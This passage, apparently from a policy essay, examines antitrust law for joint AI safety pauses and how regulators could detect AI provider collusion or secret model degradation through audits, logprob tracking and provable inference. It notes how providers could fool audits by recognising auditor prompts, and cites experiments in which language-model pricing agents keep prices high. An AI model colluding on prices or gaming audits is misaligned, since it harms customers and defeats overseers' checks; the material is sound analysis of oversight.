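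The National Cooperative Research and Production Act requires courts to judge qualifying joint ventures under the rule of reason. Companies that notify the antitrust agencies of a venture pay only actual damages, instead of triple, if they lose a suit over it. Felstead thinks the act would probably cover joint work on safety tests and the exchange of technical benchmarks. But the protection applies to people making or performing a contract, and researchers who find a flaw unexpectedly may not have one.

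The act would not protect a pause, because it covers companies that do research together and a pause is an agreement not to do research. It also excludes agreements that restrict the marketing or supply of members' products. Felstead suggests that Congress could add a narrow exception for pauses that respond to a specific danger, have a time limit and are open to review.

Companies could also write safety standards through a recognised standards body. The act protects the body but not the companies that take part. Courts are wary of participants because they can use the body's authority against competitors. In *American Society of Mechanical Engineers v. Hydrolevel* (1982), employees of a leading maker of boiler safety devices helped draft an official letter from the society implying that a new competitor's device was unsafe, and the company's salesmen then used the letter to win customers.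 The Supreme Court held the society liable. An AI standard could similarly harm competitors if the largest developers wrote a test that only their own models could pass or that only they could afford.

The antitrust lawyer Evan Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing legal routes leave companies more room for joint safety work than the debate over an antitrust waiver suggests. That seems right for testing, research and standards, but none of these routes makes an agreement to pause development legally safe.

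### A law that requires a pause, or one that permits it

Felstead considers a binding statute the cleanest solution. If the law obliged every developer to stop when a model crossed a dangerous threshold, companies that stopped would be obeying the law rather than conspiring. Legislators would have to choose the threshold and decide who measures it, and Felstead sees no sign that such a law is coming.

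A statute could also solve one of the problems that supporters of an exemption cite. US officials ask for up to 30 days with a new model before its release. In Just Security's hypothetical, several companies are willing to give them longer. A company that gave 90 days on its own would release its model 60 days later than if it had given 30, and the companies are not allowed to agree among themselves to wait. If Congress required 90 days from every company, none would be at a disadvantage for waiting and none would need an exemption.

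In July 2026 Senators Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, took the other approach and proposed an exemption as an amendment to the annual defence bill. The Congressional Record prints the text among the amendments after *Senate Resolution 801* (2026). Ten days later they and two members of the House introduced a similar proposal as a separate bill. Just Security's article supports that bill, and its authors' organisation, the Law Reform Institute, advised the sponsors.

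The amendment covers a list of risks, including weapons of mass destruction, attacks on critical infrastructure, loss of human control over an AI system, dangerous self-improvement, and theft or copying by hostile states. Companies could share information and help one another to reduce these risks. They could also coordinate on "delaying or otherwise limiting" the development or release of AI if they first gave the attorney general written notice of the risk and the proposed restriction. If sued, they would have to prove that they had acted in good faith and exclusively for a security purpose.

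That burden of proof is a safeguard, but it also makes the exemption less reassuring to companies. Because a joint delay would save the participants a great deal in development costs, a plaintiff could claim that saving money was part of the purpose, and the companies might need a trial to disprove it. Felstead's cautious general counsel would still face years in court.

Other terms favour the companies. They would have to notify the attorney general but would not need approval. The notices would be exempt from disclosure, so customers might never learn that rivals had agreed to hold back a model. The amendment rules out price fixing, market division and boycotts in its part on sharing risk information, but not in its part on delays. A stricter version could require the department to approve each delay, set an end date and publish the notice once the danger had passed.

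### How European and British law treat public benefits

European law lets companies defend agreements that restrict competition on grounds that *Professional Engineers* rules out in the United States. Under Article 101(3), such an agreement is lawful if it meets four conditions. It must improve production or promote technical or economic progress, give consumers a fair share of the benefit, restrict competition no more than necessary, and leave enough competition in the market.

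The European Commission used an earlier version of this rule in 1999 to approve an agreement among washing-machine manufacturers to stop making and importing their least efficient models. It counted both the reduction in pollution and the savings on electricity bills as benefits. An American court would have struggled to give the reduction in pollution any weight.

A pause on dangerous AI models would be harder to justify. Inefficient washing machines waste a measurable amount of electricity, but nobody can measure how much a six-month pause reduces the risk of a disaster. The Commission's guidelines count benefits to society only if the product's customers make up a substantial part of those who benefit. AI subscribers, like everyone else, would benefit from avoiding a catastrophe, so this condition may be the easiest to meet. The guidelines also accept that a sustainability agreement can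 cover a whole industry if the companies still compete hard on something important, and companies that paused could argue that they still compete on price. But they would have to prove that they met all four conditions, usually after the agreement had taken effect. The Commission also wrote this part of the guidelines with environmental and social goals in mind, not AI.

Joint safety research fits European law more easily. The Commission automatically exempts many research agreements between competitors with a combined market share of no more than 25%, if the agreements do not limit output. Anthropic and OpenAI each have more than 25% of worldwide revenue, so they would have to meet the four conditions.

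British law has similar conditions, and the UK's Competition and Markets Authority has gone further on climate change. Since 2023 it has counted a climate agreement's benefits to all UK consumers, not only those who buy the product. It also invites companies to discuss their plans in advance, and does not expect to fine those that do so openly. It has not extended this approach to AI safety. A government minister can also exclude an agreement from the competition rules for "exceptional and compelling reasons of public policy". Ministers used this power in 2020 to let supermarkets coordinate supplies during the pandemic. Such an exclusion is probably the fastest legal route to a joint pause in any of these jurisdictions, but it would protect the companies only in Britain. An American exemption would likewise not protect them in the EU.

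### Who wants an exemption?

Anthropic has been asking for clearer rules since at least 2024, when it told a US government agency that regulators should explain which kinds of safety cooperation were allowed. In September 2026 Amodei went further and asked for a waiver, though Huamani reports that he did not think the government had to take part in the companies' talks. According to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, AI companies have asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would let them slow development together. "Moat-digging" means that the administration suspects them of trying to keep competitors out.

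Ferguson said much the same three days after Amodei's essay. *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* (Godoy, 2026) quotes him as saying that "all of my alarm bells go off" when companies ask for regulation and an antitrust exemption together. He thought the regulation would protect them from newcomers, and that everyone should be "deeply suspicious" of such requests. He was giving his personal opinion and did not name Anthropic.

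His suspicion is strongest where a company would get both an exemption and rules that make it expensive to become a frontier developer. If the leaders paused under an exemption alone, outsiders would have time to catch up. With the rules also in place, the leaders could slow down without worrying about that. The Schiff–Banks amendment contains no licensing rules, so the objection applies less to it than to the companies' wider programme.

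Ferguson's 2024 dissent suggests he might still support guidance. The Justice Department has been vaguer. In April 2026, its acting antitrust chief, Omeed Assefi, said his team was weighing American leadership in AI against the risk of unlawful information-sharing and collaboration, according to Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026).

David Sacks, an investor who has advised President Trump on AI, says companies are free to slow down on their own. He is right about the law, and the *Buist* plaintiffs agree with him. Anthropic replies that a company that pauses alone only changes which company leads. In 2023 an open letter from the Future of Life Institute asked every laboratory to pause training for six months, and none did. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra in 2026, but this delayed only one faulty model.

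Critics of the large technology companies are also skeptical of an exemption. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for one "a ruse" and propose a way to structure safety talks until the federal government takes the lead.

In November the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asked a panel of antitrust experts whether AI companies need special protection to slow the release of new capabilities together. Most of those quoted in the Chamber's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed an exemption but thought guidance from the agencies would help. One warned of a long history of industries setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another preferred guidance because agencies can amend it more easily than Congress can amend a statute, and doubted that *Professional Engineers* lets anyone weigh safety against competition at all. If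 that expert is right, guidance could reassure companies about joint testing, but it could not make a pause lawful. A few wanted something stronger, such as direct regulation of AI developers. The Chamber chose the experts and published their answers without names, so the answers are better evidence of the arguments than of how opinion divides among antitrust experts.

By then, the exemption looked unlikely to pass Congress. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reports that senators had secured a narrow version in the defence bill earlier in the year, but the article's wording suggests that it did not survive later negotiations. The agencies' inquiry was nine months old when the Chamber published its panel's answers, and the experts were still asking for guidance.

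## What could a regulator detect?

The Schiff–Banks amendment would have required AI companies to tell the attorney general about a joint delay in advance. Without such a rule, an authority has to find coordination itself. Anyone can look up a monthly fee, but an authority can usually learn a training schedule only through a legal demand, an outside inspector or an employee.

| Coordination on | What anyone can observe | What takes legal powers | What may stay hidden |
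|---|---|---|---|
| Prices | Posted fees and token prices | Costs, private discounts, messages between rivals | An understanding nobody put into words |
| Quality | Test scores and changes in a model's answers | The reason for a change | A weakness present since launch |
| Capabilities | Released models and published test reports | Unreleased models and the reasons for holding them | Work that nobody started |
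| Pace | Launch dates and the trend in test scores | Training schedules and computing records | How fast the companies would otherwise have gone |

### Screening prices

A screen is a statistical test that flags markets or firms whose behaviour looks like collusion. Some screens look for prices that hardly move. Competitors adjust their prices as costs and demand change, but cartel members avoid price changes because they must agree on each one and may mistake a rival's change for cheating. In *A Variance Screen for Collusion* (2006), Rosa Abrantes-Metz, Luke Froeb and colleagues compared prices before and after a bid-rigging ring collapsed. The average price fell by 16%, and the standard deviation, which measures how much prices vary, rose by more than 200%.

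ChatGPT's $20 plan would fail this test, and so would many newspaper and streaming subscriptions. A fairer test would track the price per unit of usage. Outsiders have to estimate that price by testing the plans, as Megalaa and colleagues did.

Other screens look for breaks, which are sudden, lasting changes in prices that costs and demand do not explain. In 1994 the economists William Christie and Paul Schultz found that dealers on the NASDAQ exchange, who quoted prices in eighths of a dollar, almost never used odd eighths for 70 of 100 heavily traded shares. This kept the gap between their buying and selling prices at 25 cents or more. After newspapers reported the finding, dealers in several of the largest shares abruptly began to use odd eighths. The Justice Department investigated, and 24 firms settled in 1996.

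A third approach is to look for prices that do not follow costs. AI providers keep the cost of serving a model private, though an authority could demand the figures. Outsiders can estimate it roughly from the prices of open-weight models, because many companies sell access to the same model and competition pushes its price towards cost. But a closed model may need far more or less computing than the open model it resembles.

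Stable market shares can also be a sign of a cartel, since companies that divide up customers tend to keep the same shares from year to year. The large shift from Google to Anthropic in Menlo Ventures' figures for business API spending is hard to reconcile with an agreement to divide the market.

### Most flagged markets are innocent

Suppose that companies collude in 50 of every 1,000 markets, and that a screen catches 80% of these markets and wrongly flags 10% of the rest. It flags 40 collusive markets and 95 innocent ones, so only about 30% of the flagged markets are collusive.

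If a second screen had the same error rates, 32 collusive markets and nine or ten innocent ones would fail both, so about 77% of those markets would be collusive. This holds only if the two screens make unrelated mistakes. An innocent provider's round $20 fee could fail both a screen for unusually steady prices and a screen for prices that don't follow costs, simply because the fee stays at a round number.

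An authority interested in AI is looking at one market rather than a thousand, so what it can conclude from a flag depends on how likely it already thought collusion was. With the same screen, a flag would raise its estimate from 5% to 30%, or from 20% to 67%.

Tacit and explicit collusion can produce the same prices, but section 1 of the Sherman Act covers only the explicit kind. A flag from a price screen is therefore a good reason to ask for documents, but it does not prove an agreement. Companies that know which screens an authority uses can vary their prices enough to avoid being flagged.

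### How many questions does a quality test need?

A customer who suspects that a model has become worse can put the same questions to it every week and count the correct answers. Chance makes the score wobble, so the test needs many questions. To compare two independent tests, the number of questions needed in each is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the shares of correct answers before and after. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives the test 80% power, meaning that it notices a real change four times out of five. For a fall from 70% to 65%, this gives 7.84 × 0.4375 / 0.0025, or about 1,370 questions in each test. A fall half as large, from 70% to 67.5%, would take about 5,400.

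A regulator needs fewer questions to detect a drop in quality if it asks the same ones in both tests, because hard questions stay hard and easy ones stay easy. If 10% of the answers go from right to wrong and 5% from wrong to right, about 470 questions are enough. But a provider may learn to recognise the questions, or a later model may have seen them in training. A weekly test at the 5% level also raises two or three false alarms a year even if quality doesn't change.

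### Comparing answers with a reference

*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) compares whole answers, because counting right and wrong answers ignores most of what a model writes. The auditor gives the same prompts to a reference model and to the service being tested, then lines up pairs of answers to each prompt and counts the positions at which they match.

Suppose that two answers from the reference match at 12 positions on average, two answers from the service also match at 12, but an answer from the reference and one from the service match at only 9. The score is 12 + 12 − 2 × 9 = 6. It would be about zero if the reference and the service were running the same model. To check whether chance could explain the score, the auditor repeatedly shuffles all the answers into two random piles and recalculates it. If the real score is higher than nearly all the shuffled ones,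 the two models probably differ.

In simulations with an average of ten answers per prompt, the test had a median power of 77.4% against alterations such as quantisation, which makes a model cheaper to run by storing its numbers less precisely. Gao and colleagues then tested 31 endpoints (each is one company's service for one model) at nine companies that ran Meta's open Llama models in summer 2024. Each audit cost less than a dollar. Eleven endpoints differed from the version Meta had published, and some were further from it than a completely different model would have been. Only two of the companies had disclosed changes that could alter the output.

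Liang co-founded Together AI, one of the nine companies tested, and all of its endpoints passed. Gao and colleagues disclose this connection and ran the same test on every company.

Two services can give different answers without one being worse. On a programming task, the distance between two services' answers explained only about 39% of the variation in the gap between their accuracy.

Closed models are harder to audit because only the provider has the original. This matters less for unofficial resellers, whose answers can be compared with those of the official service. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) makes this comparison and finds that one reseller's GPT-5 was statistically distinguishable from the original. The method can expose a dishonest reseller but not OpenAI, because OpenAI's own service is the reference. An auditor of OpenAI can only compare the service with its own past, and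 so would miss a model that was weak from its first day.

### Watching for changes every hour

Before a language model writes a token, it gives every possible token a probability. Some providers report the highest of these as logarithms, or logprobs. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that sends a model the letter "x", requests a single token in reply, and checks whether the average logprobs have changed. In laboratory tests, this detected changes as small as one step of further training. At GPT-4.1's prices, hourly checks would cost 14 cents a year, compared with $146 for model equality testing and $332 for a 100-question algebra test.

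Researchers checked 189 endpoints at ten providers every hour for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes. They counted only large jumps, so they could have missed smaller changes. All but three of the 37 affected open-weight models, and none of OpenAI's 19 endpoints changed. Of the four providers they asked about earlier suspected changes, two did not reply and two would not share details.

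Only 23% of the reachable endpoints on OpenRouter report logprobs. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) presents a method that doesn't need them. It uses prompts for which two or more tokens are almost equally likely to come first in the reply, so a tiny change in the model can change the first token. The method worked on 131 endpoints at 34 providers. Stability Arena, a public website described in *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (2026), monitors endpoints continuously and shows how often each provider's version of a model has changed.

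Providers can get round such checks. A dishonest provider could recognise an auditor's unusual questions and send them to the genuine model, according to *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025). Volkswagen cheated diesel emissions tests in a similar way, using software that detected when a car was on a test bench. An auditor can reduce the risk by using ordinary customers' questions. A provider could also make its model stop sooner at busy times. This would shorten the answers without changing the first token, so a check based on that token would miss it.

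Providers can also obstruct checks, deliberately or not. In September 2025 OpenAI began to require at least 16 tokens of output from its GPT-4.1 models on OpenRouter, which ruled out one-token requests. Chauvin and colleagues date the change to a single hour on 24 September and found that OpenAI's own API still accepted them.

Cryptography offers a stronger check if providers cooperate. *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (Anthropic, 2026) describes FlashProve, a system with which a provider commits to a particular model and then proves that this model wrote a given answer. Anthropic suggests that such proofs could also help to verify compliance with pacing requirements. *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) puts the overhead at 70 to 95 times. If a proof costs 95 times as much as an ordinary answer, a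 provider that proved one answer in 10,000 would add about 1% to its costs. Customers would have to choose which answers to check after receiving them, so that the provider could not know in advance which ones it would have to prove. A proof would rule out the secret substitution of another model, but it would not show that the provider had no better model to sell.

Cheap monitoring could also help companies collude. In the repeated game described earlier, cutting the detection lag from three months to one roughly triples the displacement risk that an understanding among four companies can survive.

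### A bug, a trade-off or a plan?

An audit can detect a change in quality but cannot show why it happened. In September 2025 Anthropic published an account of three infrastructure bugs that had worsened Claude's answers in the previous weeks. One sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer documents. It affected 0.8% of the model's requests at first, but a routine change in how Anthropic distributed traffic raised this to 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August. Another bug occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers, and a third interfered with how the model chose its next token. Anthropic said it never reduces quality because of demand or server load.

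An outsider would have seen answers get worse as traffic patterns changed, which is also what secret rationing would look like. Anthropic's account is believable, because putting stray Thai characters in answers would not save money, but it relies on records that only Anthropic holds.

The changes to Claude Code in spring 2026 were less clear-cut. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* gives three causes:

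- On 4 March the company lowered the tool's default reasoning effort from high to medium, because long waits made the program seem frozen.
- On 26 March it introduced a bug that made Claude repeatedly discard its earlier reasoning in some sessions.
- On 16 April it told the model to keep its final answers to 100 words unless a task needed more. In a later test, the effect of this kind of instruction was a 3% drop in performance.

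The first change was deliberate, the second was a mistake, and the third had a side effect that weeks of internal testing missed. The first and third reduced the amount of computing Anthropic had to supply. A suspicious regulator could call that rationing, but Anthropic describes the first as the wrong trade-off and says it never intentionally degrades its models. Anthropic had reversed all three changes by 20 April.

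None of the endpoint monitors would have caught these changes, because they affected the application and not the API. Even Anthropic, which had all the code, could not reproduce the problem at first and took more than a week to find the bug.

If two providers' models became worse in the same week, the cause could be faulty software on the chips both use, or a surge in demand that left both short of computing capacity. To show coordination, an authority would need the engineering logs, staff messages about the change, and records of any contact between the providers.

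### Demanding the records

Outsiders can test only the models that a provider sells. Customers learned of the hidden limits in Claude Fable 5 because Anthropic had mentioned them in a long technical document. A provider that wanted to conceal a withheld capability could leave it out of such documents.

Before it files a civil case, the US Justice Department can issue civil investigative demands, which require companies to produce documents, answer written questions and give testimony. In criminal cases it can use grand jury subpoenas and search warrants. The European Commission can inspect offices without notice and fine a company up to 1% of its turnover for misleading answers.

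The Federal Trade Commission has a broader power under Section 6(b) of the FTC Act, which lets it order companies to report on their business even if it suspects no offence. In January 2024 it sent such orders to Alphabet, Amazon, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI for a study of AI partnerships, and its staff published a report a year later. The agency could similarly order each provider to list its large training runs since the start of 2026, with their planned and actual dates, test results, release dates and the reasons for any delay.

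Asking companies to explain delays would help a regulator most if several of them had postponed training runs in the same weeks. It would help less with a model that a company had finished but not released. Almost every finished model has some fault that could justify more work, and a company that wanted to wait for its rivals could truthfully cite one. Records also don't show projects that managers never started because they expected their rivals not to start them either.

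An authority could check a company's answers against its suppliers' records. Several providers rent computing, so cloud companies know when a large run began and how many chips it used. Data centre construction and electricity use are easier to observe, but they don't show how much computing goes to training and how much to serving customers. A provider that halved its training could use the spare chips to serve more customers, and its electricity use would hardly change.

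### Assessors with inside access

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had access to Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its employees between mid-August and late October 2026. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier.

Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, report that METR confidently ruled out growth in computing power as the cause of the acceleration. Its best guess was that AI was speeding up the research. METR also warned that its estimate might not hold for messier tasks and that Anthropic might have understated its earlier progress. Some METR staff disagreed with one another.

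In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR compared the public and private versions of a risk report that Anthropic had issued in August and concluded that the public version understated the acceleration. METR also judged that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed little risk of catastrophe but had plausibly crossed the company's own early-warning threshold.

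METR's findings are evidence against the idea that Anthropic had already slowed down by the autumn. They are less informative about the agreement alleged in *Buist*, because Amodei's essay appeared about four weeks into an eleven-week review and a change of plan would take months to affect results. METR also set out to measure how fast Anthropic was moving and why, not whether it had made promises to a rival.

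Readers also have to take much of the assessment on trust. Anthropic could redact anything that was not public, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it had removed information that "could accelerate other AI developers". METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions, and could say whether METR's findings depended on the missing material.

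Providers have a plausible reason to keep their training records confidential, and competition law gives it some support. If every provider published its training methods and schedules, each would know at once which of the others were keeping to a slowdown. A regulator can avoid this problem by reading the full evidence and keeping it confidential. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes computing and training information as commercially sensitive, and a regulator investigating the pace of development would need these records most.

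An assessor also needs a company's permission to work inside it. METR takes no payment from the companies it studies, although they give it access and free use of their models, and they could withdraw that access. But an authority can go to court if a company refuses access. An assessor that works inside several rivals knows which of them is slowing down, and if it passed that on to the others, it would become the hub of a hub-and-spoke arrangement.

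### Employees who might speak up

Company staff would know of a joint slowdown before any authority did. A US law passed in December 2020 forbids companies to retaliate against employees who report criminal antitrust offences such as price fixing. In July 2025 the Justice Department began offering rewards of up to 30% of the criminal fines a tip brings in, if the offence affects the postal service.

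Both fit a price cartel better than a pause. A researcher who hears that a training run has slipped by three months cannot easily tell whether the delay is a crime, and many researchers would approve of it. Some of the people best placed to expose an agreement to slow down signed the 2026 petition, though it asked for government backing, not a private deal.

### Leniency needs something to confess

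Authorities find many cartels because a member confesses in return for leniency, as Daimler did in the exhaust-cleaning case. In the United States, the first company to confess escapes criminal prosecution, and if it also helps the victims it can avoid triple damages.

Leniency makes each cartel member afraid that another will confess first. Suppose a member faces a $1 billion fine and a 15% chance each year that investigators find the cartel unaided. Its expected fine is $150 million a year. If it also thinks there is a 30% chance that a partner will confess, the risk rises to 15% + 85% × 30%, or about 40%, and the expected fine to about $405 million. It can avoid the fine by confessing first. Nathan Miller found in *Strategic Leniency and Cartel Enforcement* (2009) that discoveries of cartels rose when the United States introduced its modern leniency programme and later fell below the earlier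 level. This pattern is consistent with leniency first exposing cartels and then discouraging new ones.

A company that colludes tacitly has nothing to confess under a leniency program. If A and B reached $25 tacitly, neither needs immunity or has emails or minutes to hand over. Leniency may even push companies towards tacit collusion, since it makes explicit collusion riskier without changing the risk of tacit collusion.

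The programme could still work if AI providers coordinated through a vendor, because the vendor would have contracts and data to give the regulator. It would probably work poorly for a pause that the participants believed in, because someone who thinks an agreement is preventing a disaster has a reason to keep quiet that the light-bulb makers did not have.

### Inspecting the pricing program

Investigators look for communication partly because they cannot read a manager's mind. Joseph Harrington argued in *Developing Competition Law for Collusion by Autonomous Artificial Agents* (2018) that they can, however, read a pricing program, or run a copy of it, to see whether it would punish a rival for cutting its price. He proposed prohibiting programs that sustain high prices in this way, even if their owners had never communicated.

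Such a test would resemble the forced price cuts in the Calvano experiment. The inspector would feed the program an invented price cut by a rival and record its response. But, as Tran and Yu pointed out, an ordinary competitor also lowers its price when a rival does, so the inspector would have to decide how strong a response counts as punishment. Most of the language models they tested would pass Harrington's test because the models did not punish rivals, even though customers paid too much.

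*Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* (Hartline, Long and Zhang, 2024) proposes auditing a seller's data instead of its program. For each price the seller charged, the auditor checks whether a different price would have earned more on the same occasions, given rivals' prices. The average shortfall is the seller's calibrated regret. It approaches zero over time if the program adapts well to its market, but stays positive if the program holds a collusive price, because the seller keeps giving up the profit from undercutting rivals.

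In the example of A and B with the same adviser, each earned $101 million a month when both charged $27.50. A could have earned $114 million by charging $21.88, so its regret was about $13 million a month. When both charged $20, neither could have earned more by changing its price, so their regret was zero.

The auditor has to know what the seller would have earned at prices it did not charge. The first version of the audit therefore required programs to try every possible price occasionally. Hartline, Wang and Zhang (2025), in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined*, drop this requirement and use the highest regret that fits the observed data, so gaps in the data count against the seller. They do not use a simpler measure, which compares the seller's profit with that of the best single price over the whole period, because a rival can manipulate a program that satisfies only that measure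 into charging supracompetitive prices.

Hartline and colleagues think their approach points to a per se rule, under which failing the audit would be enough for liability. Such a rule would answer an old objection to banning tacit collusion, that no judge can order B to ignore A's price. B could take A's price into account, provided it responded in the way that earned B the most. But US law would have to change first, because section 1 of the Sherman Act requires an agreement.

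The audit could also flag a low price that benefits customers. If A charged $15 to win subscribers while B stayed at $20, A would earn $80 million a month instead of $90 million, and its regret of $10 million would be almost as high as in the collusive case. AI providers subsidise their subscriptions, so the rule would need an exception for prices below the most profitable level. The audit also needs many observations, but providers rarely change their list prices.

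People still set AI providers' prices, so inspecting pricing software would matter mainly if software took over setting token prices or customer discounts. A language model has no pricing rule that an inspector can read, but it leaves a record of its reasoning. Prompers and colleagues expect authorities to ask whether a company could have predicted or prevented its agent's collusion, and they advise companies to keep audit logs. An inspector should read those logs with care, because most of the agents that wrote about price wars in Tran and Yu's experiments never started one.
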